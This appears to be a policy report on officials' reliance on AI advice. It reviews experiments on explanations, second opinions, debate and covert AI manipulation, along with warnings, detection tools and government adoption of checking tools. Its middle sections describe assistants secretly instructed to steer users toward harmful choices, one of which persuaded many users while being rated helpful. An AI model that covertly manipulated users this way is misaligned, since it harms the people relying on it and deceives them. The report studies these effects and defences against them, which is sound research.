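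An explanation can also make a reader less likely to question an answer. If the adviser reads in the insulation brief only that 12% of landlords took up the grant, she may wonder where the figure came from. If she also reads that take-up was low because many landlords let flats in blocks where they don't control the outside walls, she has a sensible reason to believe the figure and may stop wondering, even though the reason could be true and the figure invented. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that explanations can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. In one experiment they reviewed, people who saw explanations rated the answers more highly and asked fewer follow-up questions.

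According to research cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations reduce over-reliance on AI when checking its answer is easier than working it out alone. For example, anyone can look at a route drawn through a maze and see whether it crosses a wall. In a policy brief, the closest equivalent is a page number with the sentence that supports the claim.

### Evidence, stated uncertainty and answering first

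People use evidence when it is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 online workers eight claims to assess. For each claim, an AI system gave a verdict, a certainty score and two documents they could open on the same screen. Some participants also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the system's uncertainty. Participants had to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or call for more research.

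Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. Those who had an explanation used the documents less, but went back to them when the explanation seemed weak. People who trusted the AI less relied on the documents more. Everyone could open the documents, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse their decisions would have been without them.

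In pilot sessions, Warren and colleagues asked people whether each claim was true, with no time limit, and found that they often read the documents and ignored the AI. For the main experiment, the researchers therefore changed the question and limited people to five minutes per claim. But an official with two short documents and enough time could reasonably ignore the AI too.

People use links to outside sources less. In an earlier question-answering study that Warren and colleagues cite, answers with sources led to less over-reliance, although people clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time. They suspect that much of the reduction came from merely seeing a credible source. The sources in that study were good, but a citation to an impressive report that doesn't support the claim might reassure readers in the same way. A department would therefore do better to show the supporting passage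 next to the claim.

Stating uncertainty has a moderate effect on how people use AI advice. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions with the help of an AI search engine. When the AI hedged in the first person, participants agreed with it less often and got more answers right, though they still followed some wrong advice. Impersonal wording, such as "it's not clear", had a weaker effect.

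Hedges and confidence scores help only to the extent that they match the model's actual errors. If 100 claims in a set of briefs are each labeled with 80% confidence and the labels are accurate, 20 of the claims are wrong, but the reader doesn't know which ones. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment in which confidence scores brought people's trust into line with the AI's accuracy but, for this reason, did not improve their decisions.

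Another approach is to make people answer before they see the advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two similar methods, which psychologists call cognitive forcing, on 199 people choosing ingredients to make meals healthier. The methods reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but they mainly helped people who enjoy demanding mental work. Participants also rated the most effective designs lowest, so a department that chose its software by staff satisfaction could easily reject them.

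Answering before seeing the AI's advice is not enough on its own to protect people from bad advice. Everyone in Jones and colleagues' experiments gave an answer and rated their confidence in it before the conversation began, yet an assistant that was always wrong still persuaded them nearly half the time when they had no feedback. A first answer gives people something to compare with the advice, but they still need a way to decide between the two. One solution is to share the first answer with a colleague, as in Helming and Marsh's procedure.

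Helping people reject bad AI advice often makes them reject more good advice too, and helping them accept good advice often makes them accept more bad advice. Palod and colleagues cite a study in which Bo and others tested several aids, including disclaimers and highlighting of uncertain text. The aids reduced over-reliance on a language model's advice but did not make people better at telling good advice from bad.

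### Second opinions

A second adviser produces a similar trade-off. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) ran three experiments in which people made decisions with an AI recommendation and, in some groups, a second opinion. When the second opinion always appeared alongside the recommendation, participants followed the AI less when it was wrong but also rejected it more when it was right. The results were similar whether the second opinion came from another person or another AI model.

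The earlier example of two independent models shows why. They disagreed on 180 questions, and the first model was right on half of those. An official who normally follows the first model, but switches to the second on half of these questions without knowing which is right, will correct 45 errors and add 45 new ones. She gains nothing unless the disagreement leads her to check further.

Results were better when participants could decide when to ask another person. In some cases this reduced over-reliance without increasing under-reliance, perhaps because people asked when they had doubts. But the most dangerous errors raise no doubts, so officials who choose when to ask may not ask about them. A sensible rule might let officials choose in routine work but require a second opinion on any figure that would change the recommendation.

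Showing disagreement can also help people understand the material. Lee, Son and colleagues (*One vs. Many*, 2024) had 252 people read one, two or three AI-written passages that answered the same question, some of them inconsistent. Inconsistency lowered participants' opinion of the AI and improved their comprehension. The benefit was clearest with two passages, which suggests that a panel of five chatbots might give a busy adviser more to read without improving their understanding.

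Blanchard and colleagues' review also found that people relied less on wrong answers when inconsistencies were visible. Both findings support showing readers where the models disagree, as Microsoft's Model Council is meant to do, rather than merging the models' drafts into a single smooth report.

### Debate

In a debate, the second adviser has to answer the first. The theory predicts that this helps a judge who knows less than the debaters. Most experiments create that gap in knowledge with a reading test, in which the debaters can see a long story but the judge sees only the question, two possible answers and whatever the debaters argue or quote.

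The first experiments found no benefit from showing people arguments for competing answers. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish and colleagues (2022) gave people written arguments for both possible answers to a question, followed by one round of counter-arguments. People did about as well without any arguments. An earlier experiment without counter-arguments had a similar result.

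Longer exchanges between skilled debaters worked better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues used human debaters who could reveal short quotations from the story. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after talking to a single adviser who argued for one answer, right or wrong. The debates were also about a third shorter than the single-adviser sessions. Errors by the honest debater caused nearly half of the judges' mistakes after debates. After single-adviser sessions, about half of the mistakes happened because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

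Khan and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without help. Weaker language models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. Judges were also more accurate with debate than with a single adviser, and their accuracy rose as the debaters became more persuasive. The software marked which quotations appeared in the story, so judges could tell when a debater had invented one.

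These comparisons favor debate in one respect, because the single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, far more often than a good AI assistant would. If an assistant were right on 95% of such questions, an official who accepted all its answers would be right more often than the judges in Khan and colleagues' debates. Debate is most valuable when the reader has a particular reason to doubt the adviser, such as a supplier's interest in the recommendation.

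Debate also seems to help more when the debaters have information that the judge lacks. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used AI judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and logic. Debate beat the single adviser throughout. It also clearly beat a judge working alone on reading tasks, where only the debaters had the text, but results were mixed on tasks where everyone had the same information. A minister who hasn't read the 300-page insulation evaluation is in a similar position to the judge without the text. If the minister and two chatbots have all read the same two-page summary, their situation is closer to the tasks with mixed results.

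People bring beliefs to political questions that they don't bring to a reading test. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Compared with a single AI adviser, debate between two AI systems improved accuracy by about 10 percentage points on the COVID-19 claims and about 4 points on the climate claims. On COVID-19, people with mainstream beliefs gained about 15 points and sceptics about 5. Debate therefore gave less help to the people whose prior beliefs were more likely to be wrong, which is a concern if a minister already has a firm view.

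The results of Jones and colleagues help explain why the opponent matters. Their assistants argued alone, and arguing for the truth gave them a clear advantage only when participants were already confident in their own answers. For a true claim to win reliably, someone has to find and point out the flaw in the false one, and the judge has to recognise it. Palod and colleagues gave participants opposing arguments for and against an answer, but neither side rebutted the other, and participants still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

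All these debates were about questions with a correct answer, so researchers could score the judge. If the minister used a debate to decide whether the government should extend the grant to private landlords, researchers could measure whether it changed her mind or improved her grasp of the evidence, but not whether she reached the right view.

### How far volunteers can stand in for officials

Some evidence suggests that officials would over-rely on AI less than paid study participants do. *A Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Many of the nine studies used paid online workers who had no stake in or knowledge of their tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Such workers earn more by finishing quickly. All four studies without the bias had experts do tasks suited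 to their jobs. Where experts did show the bias on realistic tasks, it was much weaker.

The results for the Los Angeles caseworkers are a reason not to take too much comfort from this. The caseworkers had four years' experience on average and were answering questions about their own field, but wrong suggestions still made their answers to easy questions much worse. Many officials also change subjects every year or two, so an adviser in her second week on housing may know a lot about government but no more about insulation than a volunteer does.

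Deadlines probably make over-reliance on AI worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. An official facing a minister's deadline has a stronger reason to avoid that effort than someone paid by the task, but she also has a stronger reason to make it, because her reputation is at stake. An experiment with a ten-cent reward is little evidence of which reason would prevail.

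The experiments also contain far more wrong advice than officials would get from a good model. Half of the answers in Palod and colleagues' study were wrong, and so were nearly all of the film answers. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An official who has seen a model give 97 right answers in a row could be less prepared for a wrong 98th answer than any participant in these studies was.

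In nearly all of these tasks, people accepted or rejected an answer they were shown. Kahn and colleagues could not measure whether participants would overlook something the AI had failed to mention, because participants could revise their answers only after receiving advice. These experiments therefore provide very little evidence about how many officials would notice an omission from a brief.

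## Experiments on manipulation of people, and on warnings

Researchers study how people respond to deliberately slanted advice by building assistants with a hidden aim and letting people consult them. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this with 233 people, who worked through invented problems about either money or emotional difficulties. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying more than the person needed. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an assistant.

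One assistant was neutral and tried to serve the user. A second had instructions to steer the user covertly towards a harmful option. A third had similar instructions plus a list of psychological tactics, such as charm, guilt and false urgency.

| Participants who switched | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim plus tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| To a harmful option, money | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| To the best option, money | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
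| To a harmful option, emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| To the best option, emotional | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

These figures come from the paper's results section. Its abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two, a smaller but still large gap. The list of tactics made almost no difference, so a supplier trying to bias advice might need only a sentence or two in the system prompt.

Few participants seemed to notice the manipulation. Sabour and colleagues did not ask directly whether the assistant had a hidden motive, but some people mentioned signs of one in their feedback. On money problems, 13% of those with the second assistant and 29% of those with the third did so. On emotional problems, both shares were below 10%. Others may have been suspicious but not said so. Between 76% and 87% of participants called the manipulative assistants helpful, so a satisfaction survey would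 probably not have exposed them. The choices were hypothetical, though, and people might be more careful with real money.

Sabour and colleagues distinguish manipulation, which is covert and serves a hidden objective, from persuasion, which is open and relies on logical argument. An official can't apply this distinction to an AI's reply, because the objective is in instructions she never sees.

### Manipulative tactics and how well they work

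*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, instead defines manipulation by its method, as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. The researchers looked for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, maligning an outside group and false urgency.

Nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the US and India covered public policy, investment and health. Everyone received one-sided information. Some read it on cards, and others discussed the subject with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal. The model was instructed to use manipulative tactics with one group, while its instructions for another group were not to deceive people or invent anything.

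In the policy conversations, the model used at least one of the tactics in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to, and in 8.8% when given only the goal. Both versions changed more people's minds than the cards did and led more people to agree to sign a petition, but did not differ significantly from each other. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes of view, and maligning outsiders with larger ones. These associations are only correlations, and they rely on another AI model's count of the tactics.

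This result is a problem for tools that search advice for manipulative phrases, because such a tool could reduce the number of tricks in a brief without reducing how much the brief influences its reader. The subject and country in which a supplier tests its model also matter. The AI had its largest effects on investment and its smallest on health, and results in India differed from those in Britain or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

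### Persuading with facts, true and false

The largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), measured how far people's opinions moved and, separately, whether the AI's claims were accurate. It did not try to separate manipulation from persuasion. Nearly 77,000 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Fact-checking software, validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 466,769 claims.

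Facts persuaded people more than psychological techniques did. A model told to focus on facts and evidence moved people's views by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's values, did worse than the plain instruction to persuade. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. In a smaller experiment with 304 people, *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) also found that detailed answers changed beliefs most, especially in a moderately confident tone.

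But the instructions that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Across the whole study, 81% of claims were accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when it was told to use facts and 78% when it was given other instructions. In the most persuasive set-ups, the AI made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them, or six or seven, were inaccurate. An adviser who spent five minutes checking each claim would need nearly two hours to find all the inaccurate ones.

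The false claims seem to be a by-product. When the researchers told a Llama model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The number of claims mattered more than whether they were false, so an honest supplier with a one-sided case could probably persuade people about as much as a dishonest one.

Later experiments support this explanation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set AI against 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The AI shifted people's views 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and it wrote 294 words per reply to their 54. In a second experiment, the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length. Its effect fell by 4.2 points, and it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Asking an assistant for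 short answers might therefore offer some protection, though an adviser writing a brief often needs the detail.

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, call an explanation deceptive if it argues that something false is true, or that something true is false, even when each fact in it is correct. In their experiment, 589 people rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI verdict and could then change their ratings. About half of the verdicts were wrong. When the AI called a false headline true, belief in it rose by 0.71 points, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32.

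Deceptive explanations also changed ratings more than honest ones did. That comparison may overstate the effect of deception, because people who already rate a headline correctly have little reason to change their rating when an honest explanation supports it.

Explanations for false headlines were less convincing when they did not logically support the verdict. If the insulation brief says that landlords oppose the grant because most of them own only one property, an adviser can apply this finding by asking whether the claim about ownership, even if true, would show that they oppose the grant. This won't help with a valid argument from a false premise, which she can only catch by checking the premise.

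The explanations came from GPT-3, a model far weaker than today's. The longer 2024 preprint, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, also covers trivia questions. In one example, it labels the true statement that aircraft black boxes are bright orange as deceptive. The main results don't depend on that question.

### A warning before the conversation

Since readers can't see a system's instructions, the simplest protection is to warn them in advance that it may be trying to persuade them. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested this in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Their general warning said that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue.

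Participants gave their views, and some then read a warning. All of them exchanged at least three messages with a model and gave their views again. The model argued against the participant's starting position, or for a randomly chosen side if the participant started near the middle of the scale.

In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The general warning reduced their movement towards the model's side by 1.8 points out of 100. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 contested issues, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, with Grok 4.5. Some saw the general warning, and others saw a specific one that also identified the side the model was instructed to argue. The general warning reduced movement by 3.2 points, which just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053), and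 the specific one reduced it by 3.5 points, which just met the threshold (p = 0.046).

Naming the direction of persuasion therefore made no detectable difference, although with about 400 people per group the experiment could have missed a modest one. This helps a ministry, which will rarely know which way a system leans.

Combining both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut persuasion by 48% (95% confidence interval: 37% to 60%). The general warning alone cut it by 46%. When they averaged points instead of percentages, the reduction was 2.1 points, only a quarter of the average shift of about 8.4 points among people without a warning. The two calculations weight the topics differently, so the size of the reduction is less certain than the confidence interval suggests.

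Trust in generative AI fell by 0.8 points out of 100 more with a warning than without one, which was not a significant difference (the interval runs from 2.4 points more to 0.7 points less). But this measured trust in AI in general. Every model in the experiments was used to persuade, so they could not test whether a warning leads people to reject honest, balanced answers. Orchinik and Rand list this among the questions for future work, and for a department it may be the most important one. If all its staff discounted every AI answer by half, they would lose much of the benefit of the good ones.

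### Tools that flag manipulation as it happens

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built an interface that, unlike a warning at the start, shows readers which phrases to doubt. They had 488 people ask for advice from an assistant that secretly pursued a harmful goal, such as nudging someone who wanted help with money towards risky decisions. After the assistant's third reply, about half of the participants saw a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag marked each manipulative reply. When a participant clicked on the reply, the interface highlighted the manipulative phrase, named the tactic and described the motive it might serve.

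People without the interface moved 15.3 points towards the assistant's goal, and people with it moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. The notice probably accounts for some of this, since a general warning works by itself. The experiment had no group that saw only the notice, so it can't show how much the tags added.

The tags were also unrealistically good. The assistant had to choose a tactic before writing each reply, and the interface displayed that choice, which no real manipulator would reveal. Smith and colleagues tried to produce the tags with an AI classifier that read only the conversation, but gave up. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the classifier's agreement with two human annotators was between 0.01 and 0.11. The annotators' agreement with each other was only 0.35 to 0.49. If trained people often disagree about whether a sentence is manipulative, better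 software won't entirely solve the problem of detecting manipulation.

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that had to detect manipulation itself. A second AI model read the conversation, and a cartoon dog barked when the model detected possible manipulation. The 150 participants used a scripted chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. Ten of the chatbot's 28 replies were meant to contain a manipulative pattern, such as flattery or favouring one brand.

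| Group (30 people each) | Steered suggestions accepted |
|---|---|
| No protection | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing and a writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Live alerts that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Live alerts that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the alerts that people could dismiss made a statistically significant difference. In one task, half of the unprotected group chose a more expensive, lower-rated hotel over the alternative, compared with 13% of the group with these alerts. Making people write a reply did not help further, although the researchers had expected it to work best. With 30 people in each group, the order of the middle three results could be due to chance.

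In the group that could dismiss the alerts, the second model missed an average of 1.3 of the ten scripted manipulations and raised an average of 4.1 alarms on the other 18 replies. Judged against the script, about a third of its alarms were therefore false. Some of these may have been justified, because the chatbot occasionally strayed from the script, but human coders found manipulation in only 2% of the replies meant to be neutral.

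If 1% of the replies an office received were manipulative, a tool that performed as this one did would flag about nine of the ten manipulative replies in every 1,000, along with about 224 of the 990 others. Only about 4% of its flags would be correct. A department might therefore reserve such a tool for a few high-stakes briefs.

Participants could also flag suspicious replies, but 80% of them flagged none. The alerts changed people's choices but did not lead them to flag more replies or report greater awareness of manipulation afterwards. A department that relied on staff reports would therefore have missed most of the manipulation, even among people who were resisting it. Users of Smith and colleagues' interface confronted the assistant about its motives in fewer than one in 20 of their messages, and about 40% of their messages contained no resistance.

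Neither study included an honest assistant, so the researchers could not measure how often a false alarm would lead someone to reject good advice, which is the main drawback of a tool that raises so many false alarms.

### Whether officials are harder to move

None of these experiments recruited ministers or their advisers, who may reasonably be expected to be harder to manipulate because they know their subjects, argue for a living and have staff to correct them. The best evidence for this comes from tests of honest but wrong advice, where experts doing familiar work over-relied on AI less than paid volunteers did. The evidence on persuasion is only indirect, and most of it counts against the idea.

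Knowledge of the subject helps a little. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among people who knew more. These leads don't show how far knowledgeable people moved in total. Danry and colleagues found that people who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a false headline were, if anything, more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation. The study didn't test what these people knew, so they may have been overconfident rather than well informed.

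General critical thinking skills did not clearly protect people from manipulation. In the same experiment, people who did better on puzzles that reward thinking twice were not significantly better at resisting deceptive explanations. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that participants who were better at spotting fake news flagged more of the chatbot's manipulation but accepted its suggestions just as often.

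AI's success against elite debaters does not show that it could persuade a minister, though it is sometimes the first example people think of. The debaters were trying to persuade others, and the AI never tried to change the debaters' own minds. People who argue both sides of a question for sport may also be unusually hard to convince.

Ministers have one advantage because they mostly read briefs instead of chatting with the model. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, though the message still moved people by about seven points. But the adviser who drafts the brief has the full conversation, and if it convinces her, she will make the case in her own words and with her own credibility. The minister will not see any warning that appeared on her screen.

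Staff can correct a minister swayed by an AI assistant only if the assistant has not already swayed the staff in the same direction. None of these experiments tested a team.

### One conversation and months of use

Nearly all of these results come from single sessions, with effects measured minutes later. The exception is Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study, which contacted participants again after a month. Conversations with GPT-4o had typically lasted about nine minutes, and between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

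An adviser may use the same assistant every working day. Suppose she discusses housing policy with it once a month, each conversation shifts her view by 10 points, and 40% of the total shift remains by the next conversation. After several months, her view would be nearly 7 points from where it started just before each conversation and nearly 17 points just after. The real effect could be smaller, because people have less room to move as they approach the assistant's position, or because she comes to recognise its slant. It could also be larger, because daily use leaves less time for the effect to fade.

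On the emotional problems that Sabour and colleagues tested, people made harmful switches somewhat more often in later scenarios than in earlier ones. This is a slight sign that resistance weakens with use, but the trend was not statistically significant and covered only three scenarios in one sitting.

Warnings may also become less effective with repetition. Orchinik and Rand's participants saw their warning once, just before the conversation, while an official could see the same text hundreds of times a year. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research on computer-security warnings which found that people's attention to a warning falls each time they see it, and that changing how the warning looks slows the decline.

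## Why checking tools are slow to reach public institutions

Before an official can use a warning, a second model or a citation checker, somebody has to approve its security, pay for it, decide which documents it may read and find staff to deal with whatever it flags. American and British records show how long some of these steps take, but they contain much less information about what the tools cost.

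### Security authorization

A US agency generally can't put its data into a cloud service until someone has approved the service's security. FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, does much of this work centrally so that agencies don't have to repeat it, but for years it was very slow. By mid-2024, it had authorized fewer than 350 services in ten years, and more than 75 others that individual agencies had approved were waiting for its review (FedRAMP, 2025). At its average of under 50 authorizations a year, clearing that queue would have taken at least 18 months even if no more services had joined it.

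The White House budget office called for an overhaul of FedRAMP in July 2024. The program moved nearly all its staff onto the backlog and in 2025 opened a second route called 20x. Under the older route, Rev5, a company had to find an agency to sponsor its application. FedTech's *FedRamp 20x Opens the Door to Fast Access to Secure Services* (2026) explains that 20x needs no sponsor and automates the assessments.

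Waiting times then fell sharply. GSA (2025), which runs FedRAMP, reported in August 2025 that an authorization took about five weeks, down from an average of over a year. By July, FedRAMP had completed 114 authorizations that fiscal year, more than double the previous year's total. In September, FedRAMP (2025) reported that it had cleared the Rev5 backlog and cut its final review to under 30 days. The 20x pilot had authorized only four services by August, so most of that year's improvement came from working through the backlog. By February 2026, according to FedTech, companies in the pilot had obtained authorization in under two months.

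These times probably leave out much of the companies' own work. Under Rev5, companies often spent years preparing documents, finding a sponsor and waiting. A small firm with a good citation checker might still need many months to prepare its paperwork.

In August 2025, GSA (2025) announced that FedRAMP would prioritize conversational AI services for routine use by federal workers, if they could meet the 20x requirements within two months. A tool that only checks other systems' answers may not fit that description, so officials could get AI advice before they get the tools to check it. Companies partway through Rev5 may also be able to apply without a sponsor if they submit a complete package by 16 December 2026, under a proposal described in the law firm Wiley's *FedRAMP Issues Final Proposed Changes to Cloud Authorization Process* (2026).

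FedRAMP examines whether a service protects government data, so an authorized chatbot can still hallucinate or favor its supplier's view. An agency may also need to issue its own approval, called an authority to operate, which can take months.

### USAi becomes a paid service

A shared platform can spare agencies some of that work. USAi, a GSA platform, lets federal staff give several models the same prompt. It was free when it launched in August 2025, but *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026) reported on 2 September 2026 that agencies would now pay a "platform fee plus passthrough usage costs". GSA did not answer questions about the amounts before publication.

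Ryan Palmer, who leads GSA's AI architecture, argued in October that the agency's USAi platform is worth paying for because it spares agencies months of authorization work and long trials that new models can make pointless (Bracken, 2026, *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?*). Without a shared platform, he said, agencies tend to run separate pilots and solve the same problems repeatedly. That is a good reason to share a platform, but Palmer was promoting his own agency's product, and Bracken reports no measurements of the time agencies have saved.

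When AI providers charge by use, every check costs money. If an answer costs five cents, an adviser who puts a question to two models ten times each spends a dollar, which is less than a few minutes of her time costs. If a department has software check 40 claims in each of 200 briefs a month, using three model replies per claim, it pays for 24,000 replies, or $1,200 a month. Most departments could afford that, but somebody has to justify the expense, which is hard when the benefit is that errors didn't reach a minister.

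Uncertainty about future prices may do more harm than the prices themselves. GSA's separate discount deals for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were due to expire at the end of September 2026, and at the start of that month there was no public plan to replace them. *GSA, OpenAI Reach OneGov Deal for Discounted ChatGPT Access* (Jamison, 2026) reported on 11 September a new 27-month agreement with OpenAI that also charges by use. An agency that built a checking procedure around two suppliers' models in the spring could not have known in August whether it could afford both in October.

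### The rise and closure of Redbox

Some British officials could choose between rival models before USAi existed. The Incubator for AI, a team of technologists inside government, built a chat assistant called Redbox while the Cabinet Office banned ChatGPT. *Redbox*, an official description from the science and technology department (DSIT) in April 2025, lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Users could switch between them and upload papers marked up to Official-Sensitive, a label for government information that needs extra care.

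About 2,000 people in the Cabinet Office, the science department and the prime minister's office were using Redbox in February 2025, and the number was growing by about 150 a week. They uploaded 7,000 documents that month. More than 6,000 people eventually used Redbox, exchanging 1.3 million messages with it.

According to DSIT, the Incubator designed Redbox to provide access to models, "not to evaluate, improve or rank them". A line under each reply reminded users that models make mistakes. Users could rate each reply from one to five stars, and the developers reviewed the ratings every month. Such ratings are a poor guide to accuracy because users may find even a manipulative assistant helpful, as most participants in Sabour and colleagues' study did.

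By late 2025 many departments had Microsoft's Copilot or Google's Gemini, and the Incubator retired the Redbox code that December. Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026) quotes a letter to MPs from Ian Murray, the minister for digital government. He wrote that the pilots had shown AI could make offices more efficient, but several were "now superseded by more modern, widely available platforms". Closing them freed their teams to work in areas such as social housing and education. Parlex, a tool for searching parliamentary debates, also closed, while Consult, which sorts responses to public consultations, continued.

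The decision is hard to fault on efficiency grounds, since a small government team is unlikely to keep pace with Microsoft or Google. However, the public figures don't allow a proper comparison of costs. When an MP asked in February 2025 how much the government had allocated to Redbox's family of tools, the minister Feryal Clark replied that funding would come from the Incubator's budget and depend on the department's next settlement, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

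Before it closed, Redbox let officials compare three companies' models on the same sensitive document. Departments that replaced it with a single commercial assistant got a more polished product but lost that option. Nobody seems to have considered this a drawback, perhaps because the Incubator had never presented the choice of models as a way to check their answers.

One part of Redbox survived at the Department for Business and Trade, which took the open-source code in 2024 and got its own version running within a month. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) describes how the department then added tools for particular jobs and renamed the system. It now cites sources down to the page, and its Submissions Checker reviews briefs to ministers. One policy adviser told the developers that the checker "challenges the clarity of argument and evidence bases", but Dennen and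 Chernbumroong don't report how many errors it catches or misses. The checker does a job that a general assistant doesn't do by default, which probably helped it outlast the rest of Redbox.

### Documents that a second model may not read

An official may have access to a second model but no permission to enter the document into it. Redbox's terms barred users from uploading personal information, so a Home Office caseworker could not have used it to check an AI summary of an asylum interview. Before the trade department had Redbox, its staff could use public chatbots but could not share classified information with them, according to DBT's *Redbox*.

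A question can reveal government plans even if it contains no secret material. If an adviser asks four companies' chatbots whether the government should extend the insulation grant to private landlords, all four companies hold evidence of a policy that the minister has not announced. This is a good reason to limit the number of suppliers, but doing so leaves officials with fewer companies' models to compare.

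An agency can partly avoid the conflict by running an open-weight model on its own servers, as CAISI did with the Chinese models it tested, but it then needs suitable hardware and people who can maintain the system. Many claims can be checked more easily. For example, the adviser can check the 12% take-up figure against the published evaluation without sending anyone the brief.

### Old systems, scarce skills and time to review

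Older files and software make it harder to trace claims to their sources. Redbox converted every upload to plain text, ignored images and could lose tables and footnotes. If the take-up figure appeared only in a table, a checker that read the converted text might report that a correct claim had no support, or match the number to the wrong region.

*The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025), written for Forethought, lists causes of slow AI adoption in the US government. They include outdated systems, legal requirements, convoluted purchasing, a shortage of technical staff and poor incentives. An official who tries something new takes a risk and gains little if it works. The incentives are probably worse for a checking tool, because when it works it finds problems in a colleague's draft.

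Governments also compete with higher-paying companies for specialists. Vaintrob cites an analysis in which private job advertisements were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI. Specialists who do join may struggle to change how a department works. Laura Gilbert, who led the Incubator, told MPs in evidence published by UK Parliament that the civil service's response to her team was mixed and that officials had preconceptions about technologists. Ordinary users need skills too. Redbox had 2,000 users while its training programme was still being developed, and the team worried that some expected it to work like a search engine.

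Checks also take time, which plans for saving money can easily overlook. British central government receives about 23 million answers to consultation questions a year. It estimates that sorting them by hand takes 75,000 working days and costs £20 million. If software did the sorting and people rechecked 5% of the answers at the same speed as hand-sorting, the recheck would take 3,750 working days and cost £1 million. The government would still save a lot, but a department that had already promised the full £20 million to the Treasury would have no money for the recheck.

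### What the law requires officials to keep

In its late August 2026 *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, the US National Archives told agencies which AI materials they must treat as federal records. Under this guidance, using a chatbot doesn't by itself create a record. Prompts are likely to be records if staff save them in an agency system and either circulate them or use them for official purposes beyond "personal convenience". A reply that stays on the supplier's platform doesn't necessarily count as something the agency received.

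Suppose an adviser asks two models for the take-up rate, gets 12% and 19%, and puts 12% in the brief. The brief is a record, but the 19% answer probably isn't if she never saved or shared it, even though it is the only sign that the figure was in doubt. Even when an AI draft counts as a record, an agency may be allowed to destroy it once the next version exists.

The Archives' approach has some logic, since officials have never had to keep every rough note. Agencies can also demand more, for example by requiring staff to save their prompts when they use AI to search for documents under freedom-of-information law. *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (Graham, 2026) notes that the guidance rejects a "one size fits all" rule, and *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) highlights the exemption for personal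 convenience. *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* (Ramzanali and Mullins, 2026) objects that agencies effectively shield their decisions from oversight when they create no records of their exchanges with AI.

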